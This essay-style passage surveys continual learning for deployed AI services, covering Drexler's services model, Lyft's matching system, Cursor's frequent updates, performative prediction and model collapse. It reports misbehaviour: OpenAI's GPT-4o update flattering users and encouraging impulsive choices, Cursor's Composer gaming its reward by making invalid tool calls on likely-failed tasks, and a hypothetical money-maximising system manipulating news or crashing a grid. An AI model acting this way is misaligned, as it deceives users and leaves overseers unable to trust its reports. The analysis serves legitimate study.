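Discussions of AI risk often describe reinforcement learning as producing an agent that wants reward. Drexler objects that this conflates three things: the developer, who chooses the task and the training method; the training system, which runs trial copies, scores them and adjusts their weights; and the product, which performs the task.

In the notation introduced earlier, the output y depends only on the system's state z and the input x. The update rule uses the reward r afterwards to compute the new state, z′ = U(z, x, y, r). For example, CodeBot's weights and the programmer's request determine each line of code it writes. A frozen release never runs the update rule, so CodeBot keeps working without any reward.

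Drexler points to several features of research practice that fit this account. When DeepMind trained agents on many Atari games, scores were not comparable across games, and researchers had to keep adjusting them for different games and stages of training. Such adjustments make sense for a training signal but would be odd for a measure of what the agent values. Modern training systems also combine the experience of many copies running in parallel, including moves that lower one copy's score but help the others learn. Reinforcement learning also need not produce an agent. Researchers have used it to design neural networks and to train the part of a vision system that controls where it looks.

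Nor does the training system seek reward. It hands reward out, and running the trial copies is one of its costs.

This shows that a product of reinforcement learning need not seek reward, but it doesn't establish what a particular product will do. Rohin Shah, who summarised the report in 2019, thinks it reasonable to expect that services trained on bounded tasks won't search broadly for long-term plans. He still worries about inner optimizers, which are trained systems that run their own search for a goal that may differ from the training goal. The separation is also less clean for a service with memory. If CodeBot saves its users' ratings and reads them later, the feedback becomes part of z and can affect its outputs directly.

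Drexler acknowledges that developers can merge the levels. His report's example is a reinforcement learning system with read and write access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that a company's shares will fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. Because it learns while acting on the world, nobody can examine a finished product beforehand. A CodeBot that trains on each accepted suggestion and immediately serves the new weights has the same structure, although its actions are far more limited. Keeping the levels separate gives people places to intervene, but as Drexler says, it does not rule out accidents or abuse.

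Separately trained services might also behave like an agent when they work together. Drexler sees no clear boundary between agents and non-agents, and calls for further study of the conditions under which connected services develop risky, unintended behaviour. This would require engineering research on making such systems stable and transparent, and research on agents so that developers know what behaviour to look for.

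One source of such behaviour is selection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with many different goals would find it useful to preserve themselves, gain resources and become more intelligent. Drexler expects similar tendencies across an economy of services even if no system plans for them. Services that are valuable and don't disrupt their own operation are less likely to be discarded, and they typically acquire resources by being useful. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, the word for a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they amount to a will.

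*The Resource Frame*, a later essay by Drexler, adds that selection in machine learning acts on weights, designs and training procedures, whereas evolution acted on whole organisms that had to survive. The difference is real, but customers and developers still choose which services to keep. Drexler's report lists addictive applications among the risks, since AI can please the people it harms. Training between releases gives a developer time to notice that a service is becoming addictive, but a developer who profits from this may have little reason to stop it.

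### Foundation models and learning within a session

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2. It described specialised systems for specialised services and said little about what people now call foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Adapting one model is much cheaper than training many. If training a model costs 100 units and adapting it costs 1, fifty services cost 5,000 units if developers train each from scratch, but 150 if they train one model and adapt it fifty times.

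A service with a narrow task may have much broader abilities if it is built on a general model. A translation service, for example, may also be able to write software, and only its instructions, further training and permissions keep it to translation. A flaw in the shared model can spread to every service built on it, but if only a few companies can afford to train such models, there are fewer places to look for the flaw.

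Drexler has since accepted part of this criticism. Judging from language models, he thinks general agents may be easier to build than the report implied. Language models also significantly weaken the report's claim that a single general system would be more complex than a set of services. But he thinks they support the distinction between learning and competence, because they learn a great deal from text without acting in the world. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that AI has continued to develop towards services, with many components working together and "agentic" workflows that organise bounded tasks.

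A harder problem is that a frozen model can learn while it runs. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that a system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo doubted that such a system would still be a service in Drexler's sense. Drexler had pointed out that a trained agent can run without the algorithm that trained it, but Shah objected that the usual worry is about agents that learn or plan during use. Even an agent with fixed weights could do this if it had an external memory and had learned to plan. Language models now routinely learn during use, through in-context learning and memory features.

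Drexler's report gives a partial answer in a passage about preventing AI systems from colluding. It recommends applying fixed copies without memory to one problem after another, so that no copy's decisions depend on its history. This would confine learning to a single session, but it would also rule out the memory features that many users want. A developer who keeps those features has to control what enters the memory as carefully as what enters the training data.

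### Would one general learning algorithm undo the model?

In the discussion of his summary, Shah suggested that general agents could arrive before comprehensive services if researchers found "the one true learning algorithm", a single method that learns any task well. John Maxwell replied that generality and goal-directedness are probably independent, so a developer could put the general algorithm inside each existing service without making any of them more like an agent.

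Shah mostly agreed, but predicted that somebody would still build a general agent, because services would not yet have captured most of the economic benefits. Such a discovery would thus change what people have reason to build, but not the distinction between learning and competence.

Ngo thinks the incentives already favor unified agents over services. More powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo and Shah both cite the success of end-to-end training, in which one network learns a whole task without humans dividing it into parts. Drexler replied to Shah by email that unified agents look simpler only because their mechanism is hidden.

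Since 2019, general models have replaced many specialised ones, as Ngo and Shah would have expected. But the companies that sell them mostly freeze the weights between releases, as Drexler recommended. How general a system is turned out to be largely separate from where it learns, and a highly general system can still do its main learning outside the running service.

Competition could change that. Ngo expects strong pressure to remove people from processes they slow down, and the person who approves each update is an obvious candidate for removal.

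### Delay and private experience

Drexler's 1/N limit assumes that a correction arrives promptly. Suppose instead that it takes D days to reach the copies after the first one meets the error, and that each copy meets the error λ times a day. While they wait, the N copies will meet it another NλD times on average. Adding the first encounter and dividing by N gives the expected number of encounters per copy:

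1/N + λD.

For 1,000 copies of CodeBot, with λ = 1/1,000 and a delay of 30 days, this is 0.001 + 0.03 = 0.031, so the fleet encounters the error about 31 times instead of once. With a million copies, the error is discovered sooner and the first term almost disappears. The delay is still 30 days, so the second term stays at 0.03 and the fleet encounters the error about 30,000 times.

A shorter cycle does help. If the developers could release a correction every two hours, as Cursor has done with Tab, λD would fall to about 0.00008 and the total would be close to Drexler's limit. But D includes testing time, and another week of tests would mean seven more encounters among 1,000 copies. The extra week is worthwhile if the error wastes a minute of a programmer's time and the tests might catch an update that makes CodeBot write insecure code, but it is hard to justify if each encounter lets an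 attacker into a company's network. In urgent cases the developers can switch off a feature or add a warning to an external store while they prepare the new weights, although this only works for problems they already understand.

Some experience also can't be pooled. If an error occurs only in one bank's software, other customers' experience won't reveal it any sooner. The bank may also refuse to let its data leave its own systems. Clark describes a startup called Noeri, which has raised $110 million to build models that learn continually from the proprietary data of separate organisations. Noeri wants many small, specialised models instead of one central source of knowledge.

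A service doesn't have to learn while it runs just because its data are private. The bank could collect its own records, train a separate copy on them, test it and install it, all on its own computers. It would keep the stability that Drexler values but lose the economies of scale. It would have to pay for every round of training and testing itself, and it would discover rare errors only as its own few copies encountered them.

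## The case for services that never stop learning

A service loses little by not learning while it runs if it rarely meets anything its developers haven't prepared it for, but Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi think most services meet such situations more often. In *Position*, they criticise what they call the train-then-fix paradigm, in which developers retrain a frozen system only once its performance has dropped far enough. They argue that the best system never stops learning if the world is too complex for it to learn the best behaviour before release and it still receives a reward signal afterwards, such as completed rides or accepted suggestions. They call this situation measurable deployment.

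The argument for continual learning doesn't apply to checkers, because Schaeffer and colleagues' 2007 program provably solved the game, so more learning can't improve its win rate. The argument also doesn't cover services without reliable feedback. For example, engineers can score everything a robot vacuum cleaner does in a factory, but in a home it gets feedback only occasionally.

### What it means never to stop

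The claim rests on a definition that Abel, Precup and colleagues give in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They call a problem continual if the best learners for it never stop learning, so they need to define precisely when a learner has stopped.

They start with a set of fixed behaviours, called the basis. For CodeBot, each member of the basis could be one complete setting of its weights. A learning rule takes everything that has happened so far, the history, and picks the member that acts next. The learner stops if, after some history h, it acts like a single member b forever:

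λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′.

Here λ(h) is the learner's probability distribution over actions after history h. A continual learner never reaches such a point. A problem is continual if every learner with the best possible performance, among those available, is a continual learner. It follows that no member of the basis is optimal by itself. (Abel and colleagues call λ an agent, but they use the word for any rule that turns histories into actions.)

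Abel and colleagues' main example is a simulated world with ten versions, each with its own layout and rewards. At every step there is a 0.1% chance that the world switches versions, so each lasts about 1,000 steps on average, and the learner can't see which version it is in. They compared two learners that used the same standard algorithm. One always made updates of the same size, while the other gradually reduced its updates to zero. Over 250 runs, the one that kept learning earned more reward, a result they call unsurprising.

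Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, a continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They add that hardware and network design usually limit the choice of basis in practice. With language models, though, more than one choice is still possible. If each member of CodeBot's basis can read the whole conversation, a frozen CodeBot is a single member and has stopped learning. If the members can read only the latest message, the same frozen CodeBot acts like different members as the conversation continues, so it could count as still learning. *Position* accepts that in-context learning might qualify in principle, but leaves open whether a limited context window is enough.

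### A world bigger than the model

In 2024, Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, that the real world is far more complex than anything a learner inside it can represent. This is the reason to expect that no fixed behaviour is good enough, and it implies that constant learning can help even when the rules of the world stay the same.

Suppose a predictor can store only one number, and the signal it has to predict alternates between 100 steps of 0 and 100 steps of 1. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step. A predictor that replaces its number with the latest value is wrong only once every 100 steps, so its average squared error is 0.01. It has to keep updating because it is too small to store the pattern.

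A predictor that could count to 100 would make no errors and never need to update. A fixed predictor could also match the learning one by taking the latest value as input and repeating it. A service can therefore sometimes keep up with a changing world through its inputs, without changing its weights. CodeBot, for example, could read the current documentation for a programming library each time someone asks about it.

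Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after a service is released. First, the service's own actions can change the conditions it later operates in, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. The field of performative prediction studies such effects. Second, the environment changes for other reasons, such as the seasons or worn hardware. Third, people change the service's goals, perhaps because of a new safety rule. Fourth, new situations arise that no finite training set could have included, including rare disasters that a system may treat as impossible.

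Learning from reward helps with some kinds of change more than others. If a company changes its safety rules, somebody has to change the reward before the system can learn the new goal, so a new release may be just as quick. A system can learn from a rare disaster only after it has happened. The case for continual learning is strongest for frequent changes that the service can measure, especially those it causes itself.

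*Position* includes a small experiment with gradual change. The task is to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there, with either an ordinary hinge or one that slowly rusts. One learner updated its behaviour throughout a run of 250,000 steps. The researchers copied its behaviour every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learner when the hinge was ordinary. When it rusted, the copies got worse because they hadn't learned to push hard enough, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. Copying more often would presumably narrow the gap, because less rust would form between copies.

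### Lyft's driver values

The ride-hailing company Lyft matches drivers with riders using a system that learns while it runs. It makes hundreds of millions of matches a year, and each one affects later matches because it moves a driver. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) describes how the system estimates V(s), the amount a free driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate is $225.

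Every few seconds, the system gathers the open requests and free drivers and picks the set of matches with the highest total score. Ignoring cancellations and a discount for later earnings, the score of a trip is

r + V(s′) − V(s),

where r is the fare, s is the driver's current situation and s′ is the situation at the end of the trip. Suppose that the driver in Oakland could take a $45 trip to a place where V is $200, or a $50 trip to a place where V is $150. The scores are 45 + 200 − 225 = 20 and 50 + 150 − 225 = −25, so the trip with the lower fare is better.

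The system then moves its estimate for the starting point slightly towards what the trip was worth:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)].

If the learning rate α is 0.1, the $45 trip raises the estimate for Oakland from $225 to $227. The next round of matching uses the new figure within seconds, so nobody has time to review it.

The system can learn only a narrow range of things. Its estimates are weighted sums of values for map squares, times of day, vehicle types and similar factors, and however much they change, the system still only matches drivers with riders. Azagirre and colleagues decided against deep neural networks because these were not transparent enough to use in real time for such an important part of the business.

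Lyft tested the new system by switching the whole system on and off in alternating blocks of time for a month in 2021, in all its regions. Giving it to only half the users wouldn't have worked, because moving drivers around would have affected the other half too. The benefits took two to three hours to appear, so measuring them properly required blocks of more than four hours. With the system on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated that this added over $30 million a year in revenue, and introduced the system everywhere later in 2021.

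Azagirre and colleagues call it the first documented ride-hailing system that could learn in real time. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) makes a similar claim for a dispatch system in another large market, so it is uncertain which was first.

A more serious problem is that in the off periods Lyft used its older method, which had no learned estimates of what drivers would earn later. The experiment therefore measured the combined benefit of estimating future earnings and of updating those estimates during use. Earlier systems had learned similar estimates from past trips and then kept them fixed for a period such as a week. Lyft did not test its system against one of those, so nobody can say how much of the $30 million came from continual updating.

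Some of it probably did. In one San Francisco neighbourhood, the estimates followed daily and weekly cycles, which a fixed table could store, but they also differed from one week to the next. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve and stayed there for several days, because demand was high and drivers were scarce. A fixed model could have used the calendar to prepare for New Year's Eve. But Lyft began the project during the pandemic, when demand collapsed and then recovered at different speeds in different places. A fixed model would have had more trouble with that, although it could still have adjusted somewhat if its inputs included current supply and demand.

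### Cursor's frequent releases

Behdin and colleagues' other commercial example is Cursor's Tab, which constantly meets code it was not trained on. Together, its 21% drop in suggestions and 28% higher acceptance rate give

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01,

so for the same number of requests, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. The main benefit was that Tab interrupted them less. If they had accepted 30% of suggestions before, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%.

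Jackson and colleagues mention that in 2022 GitHub's Copilot, a competing product, used a small separate model with 11 inputs to avoid bad suggestions, and showed nothing when that model's score was below 15%. They considered this workable but wanted a more general method that changed Tab itself.

Tab also fits Drexler's advice better than it first appears, because all users share one centrally trained model and Cursor gets the full benefit of their pooled experience. But its training method needs fresh data from each version. A company that released a model every three months would get four rounds of this data a year, while Cursor, whose cycle takes two hours or less, can get about twelve a day.

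But not every user has to take part. If Cursor tried new versions of Tab on only 1% of its 400 million daily requests, those versions would still receive 4 million requests a day, or about 330,000 every two hours. Cursor could train on those requests, then freeze the updated model and test it before giving it to everyone else. This might not work for Composer, since Jackson and colleagues report that its reward signal is noisy and that it needs large batches of data to show progress.

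Data from real use is valuable because simulations don't fully match real conditions. Cursor normally trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues say that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. *Position* makes a similar point about robots, which often fail outside simulation because friction, wear and sensor delays differ from the simulated ones. However, a developer can train a separate copy of the model on data from use.

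Ordinary releases produce sizeable gains too. GitHub's *The road to better completions* credits a new custom model for Copilot with a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted characters that stayed in the user's code. GitHub also improved Copilot's edit suggestions using reinforcement learning with its own grader, which let the model learn from unlabelled code. Cursor attributed the improvement in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. By comparison, updates from live use made Composer 1.5's edits stay in users' code about 2% more often. These figures have different starting points and don't show which approach is better, but they show that a company can make good progress without learning in use.

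The reward may also be a poor guide. GitHub found that focusing on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it began to measure how much code people kept as well. Tab's reward covers only one step, the user's next action, so it doesn't reflect whether the code causes a fault a month later. Lyft's estimates extend hours ahead. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to feedback that a developer can trust, and an accepted suggestion is only weak evidence that the code is secure.

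### How often to update

Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a learning rule. If a company retrains CodeBot every month and never stops, CodeBot never settles on a final set of weights. It can therefore satisfy Abel and colleagues' definition, as can a system that learns every second. The definition gives a reason not to freeze a model forever, which Drexler never recommended, but it doesn't determine how often to update the model or whether to test each update first.

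Behdin and colleagues dislike that people usually decide when and how to retrain a system, because the system then improves only as fast as people notice problems. They would rather the system decide for itself. This matters most where human knowledge is limited, and they give exploring other planets as an example. For more ordinary services, they suggest asking whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient before investing in continual learning.

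A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a service loses c dollars a day more for each day since its last update, and that every update costs K dollars to train, test and release. If updates come every T days, the average daily cost is

cT/2 + K/T,

which is lowest when T = √(2K/c). If c is 100 and K is 5,000, the best interval is 10 days. If the world changes a hundred times faster, the best interval is one day. Updating after every interaction makes sense only if the world changes very fast or each update costs almost nothing.

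At Lyft, conditions change by the hour and an update adjusts a few estimates. Factories often change more slowly. At its plant in Immenstadt, the engineering company Bosch has a system that helps workers spot defective anti-lock brake components by telling relevant error messages from irrelevant ones. The algorithms are retrained once a week. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) describes a system that predicts how long a repair will take. The system learns online because products and repair methods change over time, and the paper calls the lack of continuous updates in existing systems a critical gap. A service like this is a good candidate for learning in use because its output is only a time estimate, and the error can be measured later against the repair record.

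It is harder to decide what K should include. Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed systems aren't a safe alternative, because they either degrade or need people to intervene, and both carry risks. They recommend monitoring performance and safety constraints during use and keeping a fallback system ready. That seems reasonable for Lyft, where a bad estimate may send a driver to the wrong neighbourhood but later trips can correct the estimate. But an update that makes CodeBot less likely to refuse harmful requests may not lower its reward, so the developer would need separate tests to detect the change. Those tests add to K and make a longer interval sensible.

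### Weight updates in language models by late 2026

Cursor is the clearest example of a company that updates the weights of public language models from live use. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other providers released a new model only every few months.

News coverage can make the technology sound more advanced than it is. On 5 December 2026, the Polish technology site Benchmark.pl published *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji*, about an open model that analyses its own errors and changes its parameters. The description matches a research experiment from November. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. The model could write code to edit the weights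 and run itself to test the edits, but the software blocked ordinary training.

The researchers ran eight sessions in which the model could check its edit on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit it. It withdrew the edit in five sessions and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It made the same change to one setting in many layers, and afterwards fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. Smaller models in the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, either made no edit or made themselves much worse.

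In effect, this model did the developer's job of preparing and testing a new version. It was not a self-updating service, because it worked on practice problems instead of users' requests, started every session from the original weights, and made edits that affected only the test runs it requested.

Related experiments have gone further in some respects. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra raised a much smaller model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the smaller model's weights. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, had each edited model write the next edit so that improvements could accumulate. They used a hidden set of problems to decide which edits to keep, and after five generations accuracy on unseen problems had risen from 76.30% to 77.75%.

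*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) comes closest to learning during use. It describes a system that acts in an environment and edits its own weights every night. Each update is an explicit edit that someone can read, test and reverse. If this works in larger systems, reviewers could inspect a change to a service before it takes effect. That is much harder when training adjusts all of a model's weights at once, as it does with Composer.

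## What happens when a model learns from data its own outputs have shaped

A self-updating service partly causes the data it learns from. CodeBot suggests a function, a programmer accepts it, and the function becomes part of the company's code. Other programmers copy it, and CodeBot later trains on what they wrote. In this loop, the service produces an output, people or machines respond to it, and the update rule uses their responses as new data to change the service. The changed service then produces different outputs, and the loop repeats.

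Here the output y affects the next input x as well as the feedback r. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a user can react to the output when writing the next request, or the system can select its own next input, for instance by choosing which tool to run. Behdin and colleagues treat such effects as a reason to keep updating the system, because a fixed system falls behind the changes it causes. But each update changes the outputs again, so a learning system may never catch up either.

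### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when retraining does catch up. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is performative because it makes a promise instead of describing one.

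Machine learning usually assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model, so Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

Each new model is the best one for the data its predecessor produced. Once the new model is in use, the data change again.

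Suppose a website forecasts attendance at a weekly market, in hundreds of people. A higher forecast attracts more stallholders and therefore more visitors, so the average attendance is 10 + 0.5 times the forecast. Every week, the website retrains by setting its forecast to the average attendance that the last forecast produced. If the first forecast is 10, attendance averages 15, so the next forecast is 15, followed by 17.5 and 18.75. The forecasts approach 20, and the remaining distance halves each week. A forecast of 20 produces an average attendance of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining no longer changes it.

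With 1.2 in place of 0.5, the forecasts run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on, reaching about 322 after ten rounds. The rule sets no limit, though a real market would eventually run out of visitors. A forecast of −50 would still reproduce itself, but each round of retraining increases the forecast's distance from −50 by 20%.

Frequent updating speeds up such a loop. Ten rounds take ten years if a company retrains annually and about two days if it retrains every five hours, provided people respond that quickly. Smaller updates slow the loop but don't stop it. If the website moves its forecast only a tenth of the way towards the latest average, the distance from −50 grows by 2% a round instead of 20%.

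The general condition for convergence is

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss function determines γ, the least amount by which it curves upwards, and β, which limits how quickly its slope changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so if that number is below 1, retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so convergence is guaranteed when ε is below 1, which is why the market settles down when ε is 0.5 but need not when it is 1.2.

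If the response is too strong or the loss is the wrong shape, retraining can also make the model cycle between predictions without settling. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below ½, and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen with a navigation app. The app recommends a clear side road, drivers fill it, the app sends the next drivers back to the main road, and the side road empties again.

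These results don't transfer directly to language models. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere, but a neural network's loss does not. It also assumes that people respond to the same model in the same way, whatever models they used before.

Retraining can also treat a useful prediction as an error. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students may not graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the predictions look wrong. A model naively retrained on these results would learn that such students were never at risk, and the schools might then stop helping them.

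### The stable point and the best point

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would produce. In the market example with 0.5, the stable and optimal models are both at 20. The two differ when a prediction also affects how predictable the outcome is.

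Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In a simplified version with numbers filled in, a forecaster predicts that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θ, and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.25θ. At the stable value of θ, about 0.27, the forecast and the true chance are both about 77%, and the average squared error is about 0.179. But the error is lowest, 0.170, when θ is 0.4, which gives a forecast of 90% and a true chance of 80%. That forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

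Ordinary retraining looks for the stable point, because each round takes the latest data as given. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to find the best point, a developer has to learn how the world would respond to many different models. A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once, but can only show that it is the best by comparing it with all the alternatives. When the world responds weakly and the loss is well behaved, the two points lie close together, so the stable one is usually good enough. A training method that did search for the best point could favour exaggerated forecasts like this one, which matters for whether a service would steer its users.

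### Training on one's own output

In the market example, each model affects the next through people's reactions. A generative model can also train directly on text or images that earlier models produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the resulting problem widely known as model collapse.

The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 after each block, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to produce another, and so on. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 20 to 28 on real articles. When they mixed in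 a random 10% of the original text at every generation, the model got only slightly worse.

Later generations of the model produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also more text that the first model would never have produced. In one example, the prompt was about medieval church towers, and by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

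Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is that every dataset is a finite sample. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains this with a fair die that is rolled ten times, then reweighted so that each number's chance matches how often it came up. Any given number has a (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, chance of not appearing, so on average about one of the six disappears in the first round. A number that has disappeared can't come back, and if the process repeats enough times, only one number is left. The other causes are that a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and that training may not find the best weights.

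Storage-based learners have a version of this problem too. *RAG Collapse* mainly studies a model that retrieves documents it wrote earlier, and its responses lose variety even though nobody retrains it.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the die example, and in the first of Shumailov and colleagues' two settings, each generation's data replace everything that came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data on the internet accumulate instead. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The error on real test data rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed the same or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones. The larger size of the accumulated datasets does not fully explain this difference, because models trained on equally large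 datasets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

For linear regression they could prove the difference. Relative to the first model's error, the error after n generations is

n if the data are replaced, and
1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² if they accumulate.

After ten generations, the two sums are 10 and about 1.55. The second never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), because the n-th batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its effect on the squared error shrinks to 1/n².

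Accumulating data did not solve the problem completely. In a test on pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They proved, also for linear regression, that larger datasets can stop improving a model even if only 1% of the data is synthetic. If p is the synthetic share and Δ measures how much the synthetic data differ from real data, a model trained on plenty of data still has an extra error of about p²Δ, which more data of the same mixture can't reduce. The harm was often greater in larger models, although it may be smaller in very large ones.

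The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it can keep falling. At 1% synthetic data, a developer might never notice the remaining error, because p² is 0.0001 and the extra error is therefore 10,000 times smaller than with purely synthetic data of the same quality.

*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which a model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group considered this collapse, while the other considered it evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely for large models trained on the web, because existing web data remains available after each training run. They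 expect models to lose some rare kinds of data, but don't know how much or how quickly.

They also estimate how long total collapse would take. In a model like the die, the expected number of rounds is proportional to dataset size times the entropy, or variety, of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed anything. This is reassuring for pretraining, but a self-updating service may learn from only a few thousand of its own outputs at a time, so the same formula predicts a much faster collapse, especially if every user has a separate copy.

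Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) mentions researchers' argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to judging collapse by average error over many hypothetical training histories, since a company goes through only one. In its experiment, diversity was certain to vanish eventually. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a more practical definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data.

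The largest experiment is encouraging, but it covered only a single round of training, so errors had no chance to build up over generations. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights. When there was plenty of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training only on textbooks written entirely by a model gave clearly worse results than web text alone, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse.

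For CodeBot, the safest policy is to keep a large store of human-written code and mix it into every update. That may get harder as programmers accept more of its suggestions, because the code in their projects is no longer independent evidence of how people write. Programmers still add some information by rejecting bad suggestions, but their choices also shift the model towards what they prefer, even if no one intended to train it that way. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes earlier work showing that if a reward model selects which outputs to train on, repeated retraining gradually optimises the model for that reward.

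### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was excessively agreeable. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

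OpenAI trains its models with a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. This explanation is plausible but preliminary, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published a test that separates the effects.

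The checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. Those user trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so they favoured the same behaviour that training had encouraged. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and treat concerns about behaviour as grounds to block a release.

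This was a discrete release, and the model's weights didn't change as people talked to it. OpenAI collected ratings, trained a new version, tested it and deployed it, so the feedback loop ran only once before the company intervened. If the service had kept training on new ratings, the more agreeable answers could have earned still more approval and made the next version even more agreeable.

### Cursor's live training

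Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, continuously on a five-hour cycle, which keeps the training data close to what the current model would produce. Jackson and colleagues say that with older data, the company would be more likely to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Their account of Composer's training dates from around March 2026, when AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) discussed it.

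Cursor describes two cases in which Composer gamed its reward. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer never received a penalty for one. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

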